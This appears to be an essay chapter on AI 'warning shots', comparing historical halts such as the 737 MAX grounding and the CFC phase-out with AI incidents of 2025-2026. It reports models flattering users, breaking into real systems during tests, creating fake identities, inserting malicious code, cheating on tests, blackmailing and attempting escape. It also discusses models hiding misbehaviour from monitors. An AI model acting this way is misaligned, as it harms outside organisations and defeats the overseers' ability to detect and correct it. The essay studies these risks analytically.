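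Even imperfect inspections could be useful. In the extended version of Tan's model, a developer goes ahead if it thinks its rival is more than 65% likely to do the same. If inspections reduced that estimate from 70% to 30%, waiting would become the better choice for both sides. Countries would need to set up inspections before an emergency, because inspectors can't start checking unfamiliar data centres in the two weeks before a release.

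## What early warnings have led to

Companies and governments have responded at very different speeds to early warnings about technologies before AI. Regulators grounded an airliner model worldwide within three days of its second crash, but Britain took a century to ban asbestos. The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 provide a short record of how developers respond when their own models misbehave.

### Delays and false alarms

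In 2001 the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, 14 histories of hazards such as asbestos, benzene, overfishing and mad cow disease. For each hazard, contributors looked for the first credible scientific warning and the first effective action. The closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, reports that the gap between the two was often years or decades, and in some cases more than a century. In one of the slowest cases, a British factory inspector described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999.

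The European Environment Agency gives several reasons for the delays. Sometimes the information existed but did not reach the people who could act on it, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. Sometimes officials had loud warnings but put short-term economic or political interests first. Sometimes nobody had done the research. The British government's early position on mad cow disease relied on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves. Scientists began testing this only in 1989, three years after they identified the disease, and eventually found that cows did pass it on. The agency calls this mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm". An AI developer makes the same mistake if it concludes that a system is safe from a test that was too easy to reveal a danger.

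Acting on every warning would also be expensive if many of them were wrong. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the agency's second volume (2013), reviewed 88 cases that critics had called over-regulation. It counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not real. Four cases qualified: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and action against saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and another third were still scientifically unresolved. Most of the rest were scares that no regulator had acted on, or cases where reducing one risk had increased another.

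Four out of 88 is under 5%, but the share rises to about four in 33, or one in eight, if only the cases that science has settled count. A commentary from the Cambridge Network, a business group, objects that the definition leaves out scares that campaigners spread without persuading a regulator, and that the confidence ratings are subjective. Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* (2002), a hostile review of the first volume, complained that people invoke the precautionary principle more often than they examine it.

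In an earlier hypothetical example, a precautionary rule raised 33 false alarms for each dangerous model it caught. Hansen and Tickner's count is much more encouraging, but it doesn't refute the example, because they examined cases that critics had complained about rather than a sample of all precautionary rules, and nobody has a comparable list for AI. False alarms can also do more than economic damage, as the 1976 swine flu campaign led to some deaths.

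### Four halts

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research began before the research had harmed anyone. Scientists at a conference in 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the resulting pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it, despite protests from many scientists. It lasted seven months, until the Asilomar conference replaced it with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments.

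Gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more infectious or deadly in order to study how it might evolve, was halted in a less orderly way. In 2011 two teams caused an uproar by making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year. In October 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It asked privately funded researchers to stop but did not require them to.

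The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing the riskiest projects case by case. Scientists still disagreed about whether the work was worth the danger. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) describes a virologist's 2018 proposal to add new mutations to H7N9 bird flu and test how well the virus infected ferrets. Undark's *Should We Make Viruses More Dangerous* (2025) reports that President Trump heavily restricted gain-of-function research again in May 2025.

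Boeing's 737 MAX is a closer match for a commercial AI model. On 29 October 2018, one crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Faulty data from a single sensor had caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. The day before, another crew had experienced the same fault on the same plane and landed safely. In November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines emergency instructions for pilots. In December, its analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA still let airlines fly the 737 MAX while Boeing rewrote the software.

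A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and most other countries grounded it before the United States did on 13 March. On 12 March, Boeing's chief executive had called President Trump to say that the aircraft was safe. The FAA allowed flights again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and airlines had agreed to retrain their pilots.

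The 737 MAX case complicates the optimist's comparison between AI and planes. After the first crash, Boeing and its regulator kept the fleet flying because they thought pilots could manage the fault for a few months. Grounding it then would have cost far less than the tens of billions of dollars Boeing eventually lost. The optimist can fairly answer that once the second crash had made the pattern clear, regulators grounded every 737 MAX in the world until the repair was ready.

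Action on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damaged the ozone layer, took much longer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. The UN Environment Programme's *Vienna Convention at 40* describes how industry challenged the finding. Estimates of the damage also varied widely from year to year, which gave critics a reason to doubt the whole theory. A University of Leicester chronology lists an American ban on CFCs in aerosols in 1978 and a voluntary European limit on production in 1979.

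Twenty countries signed a general convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, but it did not require them to cut CFCs. The same year, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. According to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*, all parties to the protocol had phased out CFCs by 2010, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by the middle of this century.

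| | First warning | Halt | Who imposed it | What it covered | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | July 1974, after about a year | Scientists | The riskiest experiments, worldwide | New safety rules after 7 months |
| Gain-of-function research | 2011 | October 2014, after about three years | US government | New federal funding for work on three kinds of virus | Case-by-case review after 38 months |
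| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018 | March 2019, after four and a half months | Aviation regulators | All passenger flights | Repair and retraining; US flights allowed after 20 months |
| CFCs | 1974 | US aerosol ban in 1978, treaty in 1987 | Governments | One use at first, then nearly all | Permanent phase-out, complete in 2010 |

The gain-of-function pause lasted longer than the DNA moratorium but resolved less. Berg's group had named the event that would end their moratorium, and the FAA had a specific repair to approve. But the government stopped funding gain-of-function research without a test for whether the experiments had become safe enough. An AI developer that stopped because its model might be hiding its intentions would face the same problem, since nobody has agreed on what evidence would justify starting again.

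### How people choose such cases

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, has studied several earlier attempts to prevent technological disasters. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) examines how closely the DNA case resembles preparations for AI risk. In a later essay, she listed technologies that people had held back from even though they looked valuable, including human cloning, human genetic modification, and geoengineering. Human genetic modification might make a country more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued it, even without a treaty. Her list is good evidence that profitable technologies don't always get built.

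Past bans are weaker evidence that people would give up something as useful as AI. The writer Kaj Sotala recalls that Anders Sandberg, one of the researchers behind the unilateralist's curse, had looked into past bans and concluded that technologies are easy to ban when nobody wants them much. Chemical weapons turned out to be of limited use in modern war. Manufacturers found good substitutes for CFCs, but a company has no substitute for a model that does much of its research.

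Companies and scientists have seldom stopped risky work without government pressure. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases of self-governance in circumstances resembling AI development. Self-governance was more likely when the risk was easy to see, the field was small, respected scientists and journals supported it, and the government looked ready to step in. Frontier AI in 2026 met some of these conditions, including having few leading companies and a government that had already taken two models off the market.

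One of the six cases concerns the physicist Leo Szilard. AI Impacts reports that he patented the nuclear chain reaction, foresaw by 1934 that it could be used in explosives, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret in 1936. In 1939 he asked other physicists not to publish results that would help to build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and its publication made the other physicists' restraint ineffective.

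Every such collection reflects what its compilers were looking for. The European agency's first volume covered warnings that people ignored and that proved right. Grace looked for cases of restraint. Historians are also more likely to study disasters than quiet successes. Suppose there were 100 warnings about real dangers and people acted in time on 60 of them. If historians wrote about 10% of the successes and 90% of the failures, they would describe 6 successes and 36 failures. Readers would conclude that people act too late 86% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

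None of these histories can therefore give a probability that people would stop a dangerous AI system. They also leave out some of the hardest features of AI. Unlike a faulty aircraft, an AI system may behave better when inspectors are watching, and unlike CFCs, it may help a company invent a more powerful successor. The historical record also cannot include a technology whose first serious failure killed everyone.

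### The rollback of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and approved of foolish or dangerous ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished in about a day.

In its explanation, OpenAI admitted that before the launch some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its formal tests and a trial with users looked good, and it had no test for this kind of flattery. It promised to let such problems block future launches, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression.

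The rollback is a good example of restraint, but it was unusually easy. OpenAI had the previous version ready, so customers lost almost nothing, and the company did not need anyone else's cooperation. The rollback also removed one update without fixing the underlying fault. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that flattery was still a problem that August, months after several widely reported cases in which it had led to psychosis and suicide.

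When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. In October, California passed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. The GPT-4o episode did not prompt the law. Its sponsor introduced the bill three months before the rollback, and it passed less than six months after.

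### Break-ins during tests

The incidents of summer 2026 were more alarming because models attacked real organisations. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the tests were mistakenly connected to the internet. The company judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that they were not in a simulation and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta confirmed a similar break-in by one of its models in August, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

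Axios reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The count doesn't show how often models misbehave, since that depends on how many tests the institute ran. But it came from a government body, so the public did not have to rely on companies to report their own failures.

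Anthropic kept its models on sale. It widened its internal monitoring within five or six weeks of starting to review its records, which was fairly quick, though it had taken much longer to notice the first break-in. OpenAI went furthest of the companies involved, with its training pauses after the Hugging Face incident. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough to keep humans in charge.

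None of the AI safety bills in Congress had become law by early December, though four months is a short time for legislation. Grounding the 737 MAX required no new law, because the FAA already had the power to do it.

These incidents gave unusually clear evidence about the technology, because similar failures at four leading developers within a few months are hard to blame on one careless company. They are easier to blame on badly configured tests, which are simple to fix. A developer that accepts this explanation will secure its test machines and carry on, but it has a reason to slow down if it also worries about why the models did not respond to the evidence around them.

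### The rise in cyberattacks

In autumn 2026, attackers began using AI agents much more heavily. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven a day in the spring. Many of the new breaches probably involved AI. On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

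The official response came two or three months after the rise in attacks began and consisted mainly of warnings and advice on defence. The British agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. If the agency is right, telling organisations to protect themselves is a sensible response, and the lack of a halt to deployment is not a failure.

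A halt would also have been difficult to arrange, because no single company could have stopped the autumn attacks. Attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models, which nobody can withdraw after release, or illicitly resold access to closed models.

### What makes a warning shot work

In August 2026, researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development suggested eight criteria for a successful warning shot, meaning one that leads to effective action. They applied the criteria to pandemics, military uses and attacks on infrastructure. The table applies the same criteria to the break-ins during tests.

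| Criterion | What it requires | The break-ins of summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has to happen | Met |
| Timely | People still have time to respond | Probably met, since the models' limited abilities kept the risk low |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Mostly not met, because ordinary people felt no effects |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Weak, as companies disclosed the cases over many weeks |
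| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people thought plausible | Met for much of the public, less so for researchers |
| Attribution | People see AI as the cause | Met, because the developers named their own models |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Mixed, with calls for a slower pace and for better test security |
| Response available | A good policy is ready and has advocates | Partly met, since bills existed but were unfinished |

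The break-ins best met the criterion of attribution, which is often the hardest to meet in other kinds of disaster. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, investigators might never find out, just as scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from. The weakest result was on making an impression. In 2021 a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the south-eastern United States, and many Americans remember it, though it damaged no equipment. A more sophisticated attack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, but few people outside the security world noticed.

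The criteria also help explain the delay in grounding the 737 MAX. The first crash was sudden and horrifying, but Boeing and the FAA could still partly blame pilots and maintenance. After the second, satellite data showed that the two aircraft had followed similar paths, which made their shared cause much harder to deny.

A warning shot may not need to meet all eight criteria. If each had an independent 80% chance of being met, all eight would be met only 17% of the time, but they tend to be met together. A terrible accident, for example, is usually both visceral and sudden. The framework also defines success from one side of the debate. A rush towards better cyber defence counts as a failure because AI development would continue, but someone who thinks AI is manageable might call it a success. The framework also requires only that people believe AI was the cause, not that it was, so a false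 alarm could qualify.

The last criterion is the one people can do most about beforehand. *Will there be warning shots?* gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A small AI disaster might similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if politicians had already prepared one. The example also shows that a prepared response can be a bad one.

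### The dispute over Covid-19 and AI

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2022), the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that warning shots would help much. He treats Covid-19 as a test of how governments respond to them. The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and a laboratory accident was at least a possible cause. Yet governments did not ban gain-of-function research, which has few commercial backers and Soares considers useless. He argues that governments that cannot manage such a ban will not manage AI, where far more money depends on going ahead and the evidence of danger is more abstract.

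Several people who replied to Soares thought he was relying too heavily on one example. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that governments can do badly at one task and well at a harder one, and suggested there was perhaps a 10% chance of a sane government response on AI. Another commenter gave the slow spread of nuclear weapons as an example of the harder task going well, since countries have much stronger reasons to want a bomb than to want dangerous virus research. Others noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had both wanted to stop that spread and could pressure smaller allies. A joint halt on AI would require the United States and China to restrain themselves as well.

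Covid-19 may also be a poor test because many officials never saw it as a warning about laboratory research. If they believed that the virus came from animals, not restricting that research was at least consistent. Rob Bensinger replied that officials had also neglected vaccines, which would help regardless of where a virus came from. Oliver Habryka expected people to make similar excuses after an AI incident, such as claiming that one company's chief executive was evil.

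Nuclear weapons are also a more worrying precedent. Jacob Cannell reminded Soares that Western governments listened to physicists' warnings about the atomic bomb and then hurried to build it. Tan similarly predicted that an accident could speed up an AI race.

Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, had a different hope. He expected warning shots to change the behaviour of AI companies that already took the risk seriously, whatever governments did. Rohin Shah agreed, adding that they would lead to more alignment research. Two other replies put numbers on the argument:

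| | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot happens | Under 10% | 75% |
| It leads to the needed response | 80% | 17.5% |
| That response makes the difference | 70% | 5% |
| Overall | Under 5.6% | About 0.7% |

Lifland's 17.5% is the product of a 50% chance that the AI safety community has a good plan and a 35% chance that it has enough influence to carry it out. The two forecasts measure slightly different things, but Larsen and Lifland still disagreed sharply. Larsen thought warning shots were unlikely but often decisive, while Lifland thought they were likely but seldom decisive.

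Events since 2022 have supported Hubinger more than Soares on how companies behave. OpenAI stopped some training within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, but Larsen expected a warning shot to make it move most of its resources into alignment, a much larger change. The evidence on governments is mixed. The United States restricted gain-of-function research in 2025, but this was five years after the pandemic began, and *Will there be warning shots?* found little global coordination. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models came very quickly, but it concerned foreign access to a product, not the danger that people would lose control of AI.

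Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, respond to a proposal by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who argue that preventing small AI accidents might remove the evidence that would persuade people to ban advanced AI research, so it might be better to let some happen and use them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that this would allow serious harm for an uncertain benefit. They add that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, that a very large one might come too late, and that a deceptive AI system might give no warning at all. They would rather build support for a ban on anger over lost jobs, which are harder to dismiss as a glitch. Their plan also raises an ethical problem, because they suggest letting automation hurt workers first.

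### When warnings become rarer

Carlsmith expects some warning shots but gives several reasons not to rely on them. People may pay attention to a problem and still fail to solve it, especially if it is hard or their fix only hides the symptoms. He compares this with climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at a high level by the late 1960s, and scientists began to agree in the 1980s, yet emissions continued. AI might do its damage faster and more visibly, which would make the warning harder to ignore but leave less time to respond.

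Carlsmith expects visible misbehaviour to decline as AI systems become more capable, and the decline could begin early. A system that understands why power would be useful probably also understands that people will correct it if they catch it seeking power. If systems come to understand both at the same time, he argues, there may be only a short period of clumsy misbehaviour, or none. People might then conclude that any early problems came from a lack of intelligence and had gone away.

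Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times in a month and monitors catch 60% of the cases, so staff see 60. Its successor misbehaves 50 times but hides it better, and monitors catch only 12%, so staff see 6. Visible misbehaviour has fallen by 90%, but actual misbehaviour has only halved. Astra's perfect record in a copy of the Hugging Face scenario is hard to interpret for this reason. It could reflect real improvement or better concealment, since Astra was also much better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning.

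### Getting used to near misses

People who survive many near misses may stop fearing them. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had seen damage to its rocket seals on earlier flights that returned safely, and managers came to accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Some writers on AI safety expect the same to happen with AI. In their view, people have to infer that an event was a "warning shot", because nothing terrible happens in a near miss. The same event can look like a narrow escape to one person and like a minor bug that engineers soon fixed to another.

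It is reasonable to worry somewhat less after a harmless incident. If people initially think it equally likely that each near miss has a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance of becoming a disaster, then after ten harmless ones they should lower the probability that the 10% figure is right from 50% to about 26%. They should not dismiss it, because even at a 10% risk each time, ten near misses in a row would pass without disaster 35% of the time. Past near misses are even less reassuring if the next model is more capable, because they involved less dangerous systems.

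AI companies have already had enough incidents to make this a serious concern. *Will there be warning shots?* lists models that cheated on tests, tried to blackmail people or tried to escape in laboratory settings, and describes the public reaction as a collective shrug. Even a severe incident might not persuade everyone. In the forecasting study described at the start, the sceptics would raise their estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe only from 0.10% to 0.25% after a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage.

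Early warnings can also make a technology safer if engineers learn from them. A fire killed three astronauts in Apollo 1 in 1967, but NASA understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, and six of its seven later attempts to land people on the moon succeeded. Aviation investigators have made fatal accidents very rare in the same way. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI companies can't do this because they train models without understanding what happens inside them. That claim is too broad for the 2026 incidents, since Anthropic and OpenAI could trace how their models reached the internet and change their test environments and monitoring. Finding out why a model attacks a real company to finish a test is much harder, and closing the route it used does not remove its tendency to do so.
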